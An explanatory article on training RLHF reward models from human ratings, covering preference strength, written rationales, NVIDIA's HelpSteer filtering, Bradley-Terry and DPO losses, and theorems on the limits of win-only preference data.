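# Using graded rater scores and written reasons to train reward models

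## What raters record and how it becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people judge to be good. Developers use it for tasks where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer, such as telling an interesting story or giving tactful advice. They pay people, called raters or annotators, to compare the model's answers. They use these comparisons to build a second model, the reward model, which scores new answers, and then train the language model to score well.

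At minimum, a rater records which of two responses is better. Many projects also ask how much better it is, and some ask for a rationale, the reason in the rater's own words. Lambert (2026) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that common practice is to train on which response won and keep any ratings as metadata. Some researchers defend that practice. Others want the training signal to include the strength of the preference or the written reasons, and some object to combining the judgments of raters who disagree into a single reward.

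### From judgments to a trained model

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. The developer first collects judgments by generating two responses to a prompt and asking a rater which is better. The prompt, the two responses and the judgment together make up a preference pair. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Lambert points out that the preferred response need not be correct, since it may only be less wrong than the other.

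Raters usually answer on a Likert scale, a short ordered scale with labeled points. They can use it to rate one response, from 1 for very poor to 5 for excellent, or to compare two, from "A much better" to "B much better". An odd number of points lets the rater record a tie at the midpoint, while an even number forces a choice. Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale for comparisons but kept only which response was preferred when training the reward model.

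Such scores are at least ordinal, meaning that they put things in order. Anyone who averages them also treats them as cardinal, assuming that the distances between scores are meaningful. For example, they might assume that "much better" is as far above "better" as "better" is above "slightly better".

The second step fits the reward model. Most developers rely here on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how rewards produce choices. Each response has a hidden reward r, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

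P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so a reward from such a model has no fixed zero and is meaningful only when compared with the reward of another response to the same prompt.

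The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts it so that the choices in the data become as likely as possible, which amounts to minimising, for each pair,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response's reward is higher by 2, and 2.13 when it is lower by 2. This loss doesn't account for how strongly the rater preferred the chosen response, although some other losses do.

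In the third step, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards responses that score well. Without a constraint, this would move the model far from sensible text. Developers therefore maximise the average reward minus a penalty, β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. In the optimal solution, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is its reward, so the reward gap between two responses determines how far the odds between them move.

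Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same preference pairs without a separate reward model. It takes the optimal solution just given and solves it for the reward. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of a response is β log(π/π₀), where π is the response's probability under the model in training and π₀ its probability under the starting model. When this reward is substituted into the Bradley-Terry loss, the prompt term cancels, leaving a loss on the language model itself: −log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))). Training then makes the chosen response more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the starting model. Lambert notes that plain DPO gives every pair equal weight, so it also ignores strength of preference.

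### Five raters, two responses

All of this assumes that each pair has one winner. A hypothetical example shows how much can depend on the method for combining several raters' judgments into one label.

A woman asks a chatbot how to talk to her 82-year-old father, who should perhaps stop driving. Response A is a neat plan in numbered steps, one of which is to have his doctor raise the subject first. Response B is shorter and plainer, and advises her to begin by asking her father what he thinks. Five raters compare the two on a scale from −3 to +3, where positive scores favour A. Three find A slightly better and give +1 each, and two find B much better and give −3 each.

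A wins the majority vote, three to two. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all five votes also gives A the higher reward. A's best-fitting reward lead over B, d, maximises 3 log σ(d) + 2 log σ(−d). This happens where σ(d) = 3/5, so d = ln(1.5), or about 0.41. But the mean score is (1 + 1 + 1 − 3 − 3) / 5 = −0.6, so B wins when the scores are averaged.

Both results are arithmetically correct. Votes don't record how strong a preference is, so the two unhappy raters count the same as anyone else. The mean gives each of them three times the weight of each other rater, because it treats the scores as cardinal, with "much better" worth three times as much as "slightly better". B wins the average as long as "much better" counts for more than one and a half times as much as "slightly better".

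A developer who takes the majority vote and trains on the single label "A won" also loses the 3:2 split. The loss for that pair keeps falling as A's lead grows, and only the rest of the training limits the lead. Even a lead of 0.41 can have a large effect in the third step. If β is 0.1, for example, the best solution multiplies the odds of A against B by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58.

Each rater also writes a comment, and the case has two versions that differ in these comments. The three raters who favour A write much the same thing in both versions. They say that A is clear and practical and gives her something to do.

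- **A factual error.** Response A also states that car insurance lapses automatically when a driver turns 80. This is false, and the two dissenters noticed. One writes: "B is much better. A is wrong about the insurance, and she may frighten him with it."
- **A different value.** Response A makes no such claim. The dissenters object to going to the doctor first. One writes: "B is much better. A has her arrange things behind his back, and he is an adult."

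The two versions have identical scores, so a rule that uses only the scores has to treat them alike, even though they should be handled differently. In the version with the factual error, the three raters who chose A would probably change their minds after reading the comment, so B should win. When the disagreement is about values, raters may still disagree after reading everything, and choosing either response as the better one would mean taking a side.

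### How one dataset turns ratings into labels

Developers seldom publish how they turn raw ratings into training labels. The best available information comes from NVIDIA's HelpSteer series, which Lambert calls the largest recent human preference datasets released for models.

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected about 10,000 prompts, nearly all from a site where ChatGPT users share their conversations, and paired each with two responses from different sources, mostly NVIDIA's own models. About 1,000 raters in the United States, hired through the data company Scale AI, scored every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Three raters scored each response, and two more joined if the first three's helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. Each rater scored both responses to a prompt one after the other, because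 the team had found that this made the scores better calibrated and made careless work less likely.

After rating the responses individually, the raters compared them. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released these comparisons as a separate dataset in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The raters chose a score from −3 to 3, with no zero, or marked both responses as invalid. (In this dataset negative scores favour the first response, the reverse of the invented case.) The team left out ties to stop raters from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder at small differences. This seems to have partly worked, since raters still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs whose responses had the same helpfulness score.

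Under the guidelines, "slightly better" was for minor differences or matters of personal preference between responses that were equally correct and followed instructions equally well. "Much better" was for cases such as one correct answer against one incorrect one. By these rules, the dissenters who caught the insurance error were right to give −3, and the other three missed the error. It is less clear whether the dissenters who objected on the father's behalf followed the rules. Either they overstated a personal preference, or they did not regard his say in the matter as a question of personal preference.

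Raters also explained each choice in a free-text box, with little guidance on what to write. The explanations averaged about 500 characters. A few raters used the box to write that the two responses were equally good, which they could not record on the scale.

The team then filtered the tasks, each of which had three to five raters. For each task, they kept the three scores that were closest together, and dropped the task if those three spanned more than two points. Scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, leave −1, 2 and 3, which span four points. This removed 10% of tasks and left 9,125. For each remaining task, the team took the mean of the three scores and rounded it to a whole number. They then dropped the 22% of these tasks whose rounded mean was zero, as happens with −1, −1 and 1, which left 7,118 preference pairs.

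The closest three of the five raters' scores are +1, +1 and +1, which have a mean of 1 and no spread. The pair enters the training set as "A slightly better", with perfect agreement. The procedure discards both scores of −3, although averaging all five scores would have picked B. For its main set of justifications, the team picked one per task, written by a rater whose own score equalled the final label. The rater who made the remark about the insurance gave −3, so that remark was not eligible.

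### Agreement before and after filtering

The team checked its work with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between raters that corrects for luck. Two people who choose at random will sometimes agree, so kappa takes the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two raters agree on 70% of cases and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.4. The HelpSteer papers use a quadratic-weighted version, which weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two scores. On the five-point helpfulness scale, a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap. This suits ordered scores, where raters who give −3 and 3 disagree much more than raters who give −1 and 1.

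Weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw preference scores, which Wang and colleagues describe as moderate. It rose to 0.843 when they kept the closest three scores and dropped the tasks with a wide spread. When they also dropped the zeros, it rose to 0.878, which they describe as strong.

Part of this rise is built in, because the procedure removes disagreement. Because the scale has no zero, three scores within two points of each other can favour different responses only if they are a mix of −1s and 1s. Every such mix averages to a third of a point in one direction or the other, which rounds to zero. After both cuts, the remaining scores for any task must therefore all favour the same response.

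The weighted kappa of 0.878 is also poor evidence that raters agree about strength. If raters always agreed on the winner but picked one of the three strengths at random, weighted kappa would still be about 0.86, or 0.77 if −1 and 1 count as neighbouring points on the scale. The raw 0.489 is a better measure of how much people who compared the same two responses agreed.

The team uses these filters because, in its view, nobody can estimate the true preference with confidence when raters are far apart, and doubtful labels add noise to training. Some of the disagreement in such projects does come from careless work. For the earlier helpfulness ratings, Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines with the vendor, put every annotation through at least two human reviews and removed raters who consistently disagreed with others. Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706, and a last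 filter on spread raised it to 0.791. It is hard to tell how much of the rise came from better work and how much from selection, because the team also kept only the three annotations in closest agreement. The dataset excludes about half of all annotations. The team acknowledges that raters can also differ because of "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences".

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a group that includes several members of the HelpSteer team, examines the unfiltered HelpSteer2 ratings of about 12,000 pairs of responses, including the disagreements that were later discarded. The researchers took the difference between a rater's two helpfulness scores as that rater's preference. In 24% of pairs, raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Weighted kappa was 0.389. The researchers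 then read a sample of these pairs and noted the causes of disagreement, of which a pair could have several. In the HelpSteer2 sample, differences over length played a part in 44% of pairs, differences over format in 32%, ambiguous prompts in 22% and taste in writing in 22%. Errors in a response, which one rater may catch and another miss, played a part in 24%.

Cases like the insurance error make up perhaps a quarter of such disputes. Differences of taste or interpretation are more common, and most concern smaller matters than an old man's independence. A filter on the scores removes both kinds, including the cases in which the outlier was the only rater who had checked the facts.

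### What changed in HelpSteer3

A year later, NVIDIA repeated the exercise on a larger scale. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) added science and engineering, programming, and 13 languages other than English to the general prompts of the earlier set. It also had stricter requirements for raters: a relevant degree for science prompts, experience as a software engineer for code, and fluency in the language for multilingual prompts.

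| | HelpSteer2-Preference | HelpSteer3-Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Samples, including zero averages | 9,125 | 40,476 |
| Domains | General, English only | General 46%, code 22%, multilingual 20%, science and engineering 12% |
| Raters | About 1,000, in the US | Over 6,400, from 77 countries and regions |
| Raters per sample | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 |
| Tie option for raters | None | None |
| Average length of a justification | 483 characters | 215 characters |
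| Weighted kappa after filtering | 0.878 | 0.890 |

The justifications are shorter because the new guidelines asked for one or two sentences. The guidelines also defined strength more precisely by linking it to the gap between the two helpfulness scores, with "slightly better" for a gap of at most one point and "much better" for a gap of two or more. The kappa figures are almost equal, but the later analysis keeps the samples that average to zero, so the fairer comparison is probably with the earlier set's 0.843.

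Raters could not choose zero, but the published scale includes it, and NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, the dataset's description, explains it as "about the same". A zero arises only when the three raters whose scores are closest lean slightly in different directions, so it covers both near-equal responses and mild disagreement about unequal ones. NVIDIA publishes these samples with the rest, along with up to three individual scores and reasons for each, but Wang and colleagues left the zeros out when they trained their own reward models. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3*, which prepares the data for DPO, uses only the sign of the score, so −1 and −3 give the same training pair. For a zero, it uses the first response as both the chosen and the rejected one and logs a warning. The two are identical, so DPO has no difference to learn from and the pair has no effect on the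 model.

Preference strengths in the larger set may also depend on which company supplied the raters. Scale AI supplied them for the general, science and code portions, where scores cluster around "better" in one direction or the other. Translated supplied them for the multilingual portion, where scores cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that one vendor may have trained its raters to give firmer verdicts, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, which would make the responses closer in quality. If the vendors are the cause, a 2 from one vendor's raters represents a different strength of preference than a 2 from the other's.

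The written reasons let a reader see why raters gave the scores that make up a label. One sample in NVIDIA's description concerns a small encryption program in JavaScript. Three raters scored the comparison −1, −3 and −2, which gives a label of −2, and all of them preferred the first response. The rater who gave −1 wrote that this response needed some improvements, while the rater who gave −3 wrote that it followed the instruction accurately and thoroughly. In separate written assessments of the same program, one rater calls the code fully correct and another finds that it inserts the wrong letter. The filter kept the sample because the three scores span only two points.

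## The case for recording only which response is better

The simplest position is that developers need only record which response is better, without graded scores or comments. People can easily choose between two answers without a shared rating scale, and their choices are cheap enough to collect by the hundred thousand. If the extra detail in a graded score is mostly noise, the money is better spent on more pairs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes comparison as "often easier and more reliable than absolute scoring".

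Most of the published evidence contrasts pairwise comparisons with scores for single responses. But raters can also compare two responses and record how much better the winner is. Evidence against scoring single responses doesn't automatically count against these graded comparisons.

### What Christiano and colleagues compared

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal or said they could not compare them. The researchers asked for comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks, but they published no measurements of this.

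"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested comparisons against scores, using labels from a program that knew the true reward rather than from humans. One reward model was given the winner of each pair of clips, and another was given the exact total reward of each clip. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, even though the scores were perfect. The researchers think this is because the totals varied widely in size, which makes them hard to predict directly. On the Atari games, where they reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of label consistently worked better. The test therefore supports comparisons as a training target, but it can't show that human scores are noisy, since no human gave any.

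*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports experiments on a variety of tasks in which people's scores often had significantly higher error per judgment than their comparisons. If people compare more accurately than they score, comparisons can give the better estimate, even though scores can be turned into an order and the reverse is impossible. Scores would never be the worse data if a comparison were just two scores with the numbers removed, but a direct comparison can be more accurate than the order implied by separate scores.

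The advantage of comparisons depends on how much noisier ratings are. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) proves that comparisons do better when human ratings are extremely biased, but finds no provable advantage when bias and uncertainty are equally strong in both. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that comparisons by ordinary annotators measured social-science concepts more reliably than experts' direct ratings. It also warns that studies of comparisons often lack a proper baseline of direct scores.

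The argument that comparisons are cheap to collect also has limits. Christiano's contractors took three to five seconds to compare two short clips, and the team estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Reading two long answers takes far more time. Comparing can also require more judgments, since five responses need only five scores but form ten pairs. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), where a language model does the judging, comparing takes about thirty times as many calls as scoring.

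### What the early language-model projects kept

For InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI had raters rank four to nine responses to a prompt at once instead of comparing each pair separately (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The loss gives every pair equal weight, whether it compares the best response with the worst or with the second best. Raters also scored each response's overall quality from 1 to 7, but the loss did not use these scores.

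An earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), asked raters to mark on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than another. The training loss used only which summary the rater preferred. The researchers used the confidence levels to build a cleaner test set for choosing between reward models. For each rater, they kept only the labels above the confidence level at which they expected that rater to agree with them 80% of the time. The need for separate thresholds suggests that raters used the scale differently. For training, they found that low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones but still worth including.

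Anthropic also used preference strength only to filter comparisons. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), its researchers dropped those that raters had marked with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally.

Enough binary labels can still reveal something about the strength of raters' preferences. Raters tend to split on close pairs and agree on clear ones, so a reward model that predicts their choices well has to give close pairs a small difference in reward and clear pairs a large one. When Anthropic trained reward models on helpfulness comparisons alone, the difference in reward predicted very accurately how often people would prefer the higher-scoring response. Supporters of binary labels can therefore argue that asking about strength is redundant. But the difference in reward measures how predictable a choice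 is, which need not match how much it matters. For example, nearly everyone may prefer an answer without a typo, even if they prefer it only slightly.

### How graded scores go wrong

Raters use scales differently. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) quotes an older complaint that people "often use completely different ranges of scores to express identical preferences". Recent studies find such differences among language models too. In *StereoTales* (2026), language models rating the harmfulness of stereotypes avoided the top of the scale, while people used it more freely. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses Rasch measurement, a statistical method that separates a rater's severity from the quality of the thing rated. Among 34 language-model raters, severity correlated with the model's score on an index of general ability (r = 0.52).

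Suppose that Ruth, Omar and Lena each score four responses from 1 to 7. They all agree that W is the worst, that X and Y are equally good, and that Z is better than X by as much as X is better than W. But Lena uses the scale differently from Ruth and Omar.

| Rater | W | X | Y | Z | Standardised scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| Omar | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
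| Lena | 1 | 6 | 6 | 7 | −1.71, 0.43, 0.43, 0.85 |

If Ruth scored only W and Omar only X, the worse response would win by 4 to 3. The developer can correct this by standardising the scores, which means subtracting each rater's mean from that rater's scores and dividing by the rater's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Ruth's mean is 5 and her standard deviation is 0.71, while Omar's are 3 and 1.41. After standardising, their scores are identical.

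Standardising doesn't fix Lena's scores, because it only shifts and stretches her scale, and the steps on her scale are uneven. She gives every acceptable response a 6 or a 7, so her standardised scores put X 2.13 above W but Z only 0.43 above X, although she thinks the two differences in quality are equal.

Standardising can also remove real differences. If Ruth had scored four excellent responses and Omar four poor ones, it would hide that Ruth's were better. Omar may also use a wide range because he feels strongly, and nobody can tell from his scores alone whether he does. When each score compares two responses, subtracting the mean can reverse a preference. If a rater gives +1, +1 and +3, all favouring the first response, the mean is 1.67, and subtracting it turns both +1s into votes for the second. Dividing by the spread without subtracting the mean avoids this.

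Recording only the order avoids all these problems. Ruth, Omar and Lena would all prefer Z to X and X to W. A binary label stays correct however a rater uses the scale, as long as the rater scores better responses higher.

A rater's standards may also drift over time. Someone who has become stricter since Monday will give lower scores on Friday but should still prefer the same response. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) lists such changing biases among the problems that comparisons avoid. But there is little evidence that drift is a serious problem among paid raters. OpenAI's summarisation team checked for it by including the same kind of comparison in most batches, and the results stayed roughly constant. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of pairs of responses and saw some pairs again after a long delay, in reverse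 order. Across 24 repeats for each of three questions, no score moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. Judgments of quality may be less stable than these judgments of similarity, though.

A harder problem is that "slightly better" has no fixed size. Some scales also measure the rater's confidence, either instead of the strength of the preference or along with it. OpenAI's nine-point scale measured confidence, but a rater can be certain that a difference is tiny. Meta's four-level scale for *Llama 2* (2023) combined the two in its lowest level, "negligibly better/ unsure". NVIDIA's later guidelines defined strength as the gap between two helpfulness scores, which leaves open how much a point of helpfulness is worth.

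Changing the range of a rating scale can also change the scores. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) varied the range while keeping the criteria and interface the same, and people and language models agreed most on a scale from 0 to 5. When a language model compares two responses, simply choosing the better one may work best. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) tested several scales for such comparisons, and the two-point scale performed best overall.

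Scores are also least informative when all the items are good. *Introspective X Training* (2026), which used a language model to rate training documents, recommends comparisons for carefully selected collections, where separate scores bunch together. This may become a bigger problem for human raters too, as models improve and give fewer plainly bad answers.

### When ratings and rankings conflict

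If scores and direct comparisons expressed the same opinion, the response with the higher score should usually win the comparison. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this on 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowdworkers scored the 1,000 responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen others compared the pairs and could answer "equal". Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined the judgments of three of them before checking whether the scores and comparisons favoured the same response.

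The two methods gave conflicting results for 59.4% of pairs. Most of these conflicts were mild, because in 45% of all pairs one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The methods produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs, although that is about a third of the pairs for which both produced a winner.

Some of this conflict comes from the people rather than the method, since different workers did the scoring and the comparing. To measure how much people disagree when they use the same method, the team checked a fourth person's comparisons against the combined view of the other three, giving half a point when only one side answered "equal". Agreement was 62.7%, and by the same measure, agreement between the scores and the comparisons was 63%, so the two methods conflicted about as much as people who used the same method.

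The team also had a single language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, do both tasks for 42,000 pairs, which removes the difference between people. Its scores and comparisons conflicted in 58% of cases. When both produced a winner, the winners differed 38% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. So the method seems to matter, at least for that model. Scoring two responses side by side also conflicted with scoring them separately in 58% of 500 pairs. One possible reason is that people attend to different qualities when they can see the alternative. In one example, those who compared the responses liked the denser one and found the other dull, while those who scored them marked the denser one down for not following the instructions.

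Bansal and colleagues then trained reward models on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and comparisons and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses. Human judges compared the picks with an older OpenAI model's answers. Unselected Alpaca responses won 33.9% of the time, those picked with the score-trained model 39.2%, and those picked with the comparison-trained model 45.1%. But when people scored the responses instead, the score-trained model gained 5 points over the unselected responses and the comparison-trained model gained 4.3. Each model did better than the other when the test used the kind of judgment it was trained on. A win for comparisons in a test that uses comparisons is therefore weak evidence that they are the better training data.

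### Why Meta added strength and then removed it

For Llama 2, Meta tried including the strength of raters' preferences in the reward model's loss. Raters wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and marked how much better their choice was. Meta collected 1.4 million of these comparisons in 14 weekly batches. It used comparisons mainly because they let it collect the widest variety of prompts.

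The team added a margin to the loss, which pushes the reward model to leave a larger gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses when the rater's preference is stronger. The team tested a small and a large margin on its helpfulness data. The table gives outcome accuracy, the percentage of pairs in which the reward model scored the rater's preferred response higher.

| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
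|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small margin | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large margin | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The best average gain was half a percentage point, and Meta published no error bars. The large margin improved accuracy most on pairs with a clear preference and slightly reduced it on the closest pairs. It also pushed rewards towards two extremes, which the team noted could affect reinforcement learning.

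More data could have produced a similar gain. In OpenAI's summarisation project, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 points. If the same rate applied to Llama 2, gaining half a point would take a little over a third more data. Meta's last two weekly batches enlarged its dataset by nearly half. This estimate is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it shows why a company that can buy comparisons in bulk might not bother with a margin.

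Meta dropped the margin a year later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) cites "diminishing improvements after data scaling" but gives no figures. One plausible explanation is that a large enough set of binary choices already shows which differences are large. Another is that more of the pairs were near-ties, for which the margin was zero. Near-ties had become much more common during the Llama 2 project as the models improved.

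Meta still asked Llama 3's raters how strongly they preferred a response, using four levels, and trained only on pairs marked "better" or "significantly better". This filter may itself have made a margin less useful, because it left only two levels to distinguish. Meta's experience supports leaving preference strength out of the loss when data are plentiful, but it does not support removing the question from the rating form.

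### Noise and weights in binary labels

Critics reply that binary labels are noisy too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people repeated 75 comparisons in a second session and preferred the same response in 68% of them. The figure was 73.9% when they had first answered "much better" and 58.6% when they had answered "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the difference could be due to chance, but Llama 2's reward models were also least accurate on the pairs closest in quality.

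Different people also disagree with each other. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, 73% agreement would mean that each rater went against the more common view about one time in six. Unlike a binary record, a strength rating can help show which labels those might be. A developer can treat "slightly better" as a sign that the label is less reliable, even if nobody knows exactly how large a difference it means.

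Badly calibrated scores can also carry information that an order doesn't. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* considers two papers, each scored by a different, randomly assigned reviewer on a personal scale that nobody else knows. Neither reviewer has compared the papers, so there is no order to use, but the scores still help. An editor can choose the higher-scoring paper with a probability that starts at one half and rises with the gap between the scores. This beats a coin toss on average because each reviewer would have given the better paper the higher score. In RLHF, one rater normally sees both responses, so this argument matters mainly when developers compare responses rated by different people.

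Sometimes a score also lets a developer correct a bias later. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) recommends continuous ratings for spoken responses, because listeners hear one response after the other and the order affects their judgment. A developer who knows the size of that effect can adjust a score, but can't tell which binary choices the order reversed.

The same study suggests that knowing how much two responses differ in quality can save money. Where an AI model's ratings showed the widest gap between two responses, a single person picked the same winner as the full panel on 76–78% of prompts, compared with 49–52% where the gap was narrowest. Using two raters instead of three on the wide-gap prompts would cut their annotation cost by about a third.

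Discarding preference strength is also a choice about weights, because a binary loss counts "much better" and "slightly better" equally. A developer who doubts that "much better" should count exactly three times as much as "slightly better" still has to justify counting them equally. Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, and Meta dropped the two weakest levels for Llama 3. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that alignment needs cardinal feedback, which measures how much better one response is than another.

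In the example of the father who should perhaps stop driving, A wins because every rater's vote counts equally. Equal weighting is hard to defend if the two dissenters have noticed a false claim about insurance, but easier to defend if the raters differ over values, because it keeps anyone from gaining influence by marking every preference as "much better".

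## The case for recording how much better it is

In practice, a change that improves some answers makes others worse, and the developer has to decide which gains are worth which losses. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum of MIT argue that the developer can't decide this by knowing only which response is better for each prompt. That knowledge would be enough if training could improve every answer at once, and equal weights would then do little harm.

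Their opening example compares two models on three prompts. On one prompt, Model A avoids a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100. On each of the other two, Model B has slightly better spelling or style, an improvement worth 0.2. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is better overall by 100 to 0.4.

Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out preference pairs through a DPO run to see whether real training involves such trade-offs. The average loss fell, but for 27% of the prompts it ended higher than it began. Some of these rises may not be real trade-offs, because the pairs may have had wrong labels or the model may have failed to generalise to them.

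### The impossibility theorem

A language model π gives each response y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x). Training can reach only some models, those close enough to the starting model, and F stands for this feasible set. The developer has a preference over whole models, written ≿, where π ≿ π′ means that π is at least as good as π′. Whitfill and Slocum assume that this preference is consistent enough to write a model's value as a sum:

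U(π) = Σₓ Σᵧ π(y|x) r(x, y)

Here r(x, y) is the value of answering prompt x with response y, including how much the prompt matters. The sum doesn't apply to developers who value a gain on one prompt differently depending on how the model does on the others.

The ordinal dataset D lists prompts, pairs of responses and the winner of each pair. A training algorithm f takes D and F and returns a model from F. The theorem is that no algorithm f satisfies

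f(D, F) ≿ π for every π in F, whatever F and ≿ are.

The theorem means that no method that uses only winners can be relied on to find the best available model. It covers RLHF, DPO and any future method of this kind, because the proof does not depend on how f works.

The proof uses two models, π₁ and π₂, that differ on only two prompts. Suppose the first prompt is the question about the father who perhaps should stop driving, and only π₁ avoids the false claim about his insurance. The second prompt asks for a birthday toast, and π₂ writes a slightly wittier one than π₁. Suppose also that one developer runs a general assistant and another sells an app for writing speeches.

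| | Value of π₁'s gain on the driving question | Value of π₂'s gain on the toast | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 10 | 1 | π₁ |
| Speech-writing app | 1 | 3 | π₂ |

Both developers prefer π₁'s answer about driving and π₂'s toast, so they record identical labels. The algorithm receives the same D and F from each and must return the same model, but the maker of the speech app needs π₂ and the other developer needs π₁. More labels don't help, because the developers would agree on the winner of any further pair of responses to the same prompt.

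The two developers are alternatives in a thought experiment, and nobody is trying to satisfy both. Whitfill and Slocum say they are optimising one party's preference, normally the developer's. A developer who labelled every pair alone would therefore have the same problem, so the theorem is not about combining the preferences of people who disagree.

The theorem shows that an algorithm can fail, but not how often or how badly. If most gains are about equally valuable, counting wins will usually find a good model.

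### Why the Bradley-Terry model doesn't escape

RLHF uses the Bradley-Terry model to infer the size of an improvement from how often people agree on it. If 99% of people prefer a response without an obvious typo, and 99% prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice, the model assigns both improvements the same difference in reward, ln(99), or about 4.6.

Whitfill and Slocum add that most datasets compare each pair of responses only once, so there is no frequency to measure. A reward model can partly make up for this by learning from similar pairs, but it still recovers only how often people would agree.

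Under strict conditions, the Bradley-Terry model can recover how much better one option is than another. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what unlimited data of different kinds can reveal about a reward. Error-free comparisons show little more than the order of the options. Comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise show more, because people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so the error rate indicates the size of the gap. This works only if the errors follow the assumed formula exactly and people judge each pair many times.

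Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove that with a small change to the formula, training can still end far from the best model. In their version, people choose A over B with probability u(A) / (u(A) + u(B)), where u is the value of a response. If one prompt has responses worth 2 and 1, and another has responses worth 0.02 and 0.01, people choose the better response 67% of the time on both, so the frequencies don't show which prompt has more at stake.

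Raters' attention may also vary between prompts. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) finds that when it does, a Bradley-Terry fit can even reverse the true ranking. A comparison may look like a near-tie because most raters never reached a serious error deep in a long answer.

### How much value a list of winners can lose

Zhao and colleagues also quantify the theoretical argument. They assume that a language model learns a set of strategies in pretraining, and that later training only decides which strategy to use for which query. Trade-offs arise because there are far more queries than the model can tell apart, so it has to treat many of them alike.

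Suppose a model must use the same strategy for all three of a set of queries. A direct strategy is worth 1, 1 and 0, and a cautious one is worth 0.9 each time. The direct strategy wins two of the three comparisons, but the cautious one is worth more in total, 2.7 against 2. Strategies that are rarely the best but never bad do poorly when only wins count.

For any method that uses only comparisons, there is an objective for which the ratio of the best attainable model's value to the trained model's value grows at least in proportion to √m, where m is the number of strategies. This general result holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. Like Whitfill and Slocum's theorem, it does not depend on people disagreeing, and it describes the worst case.

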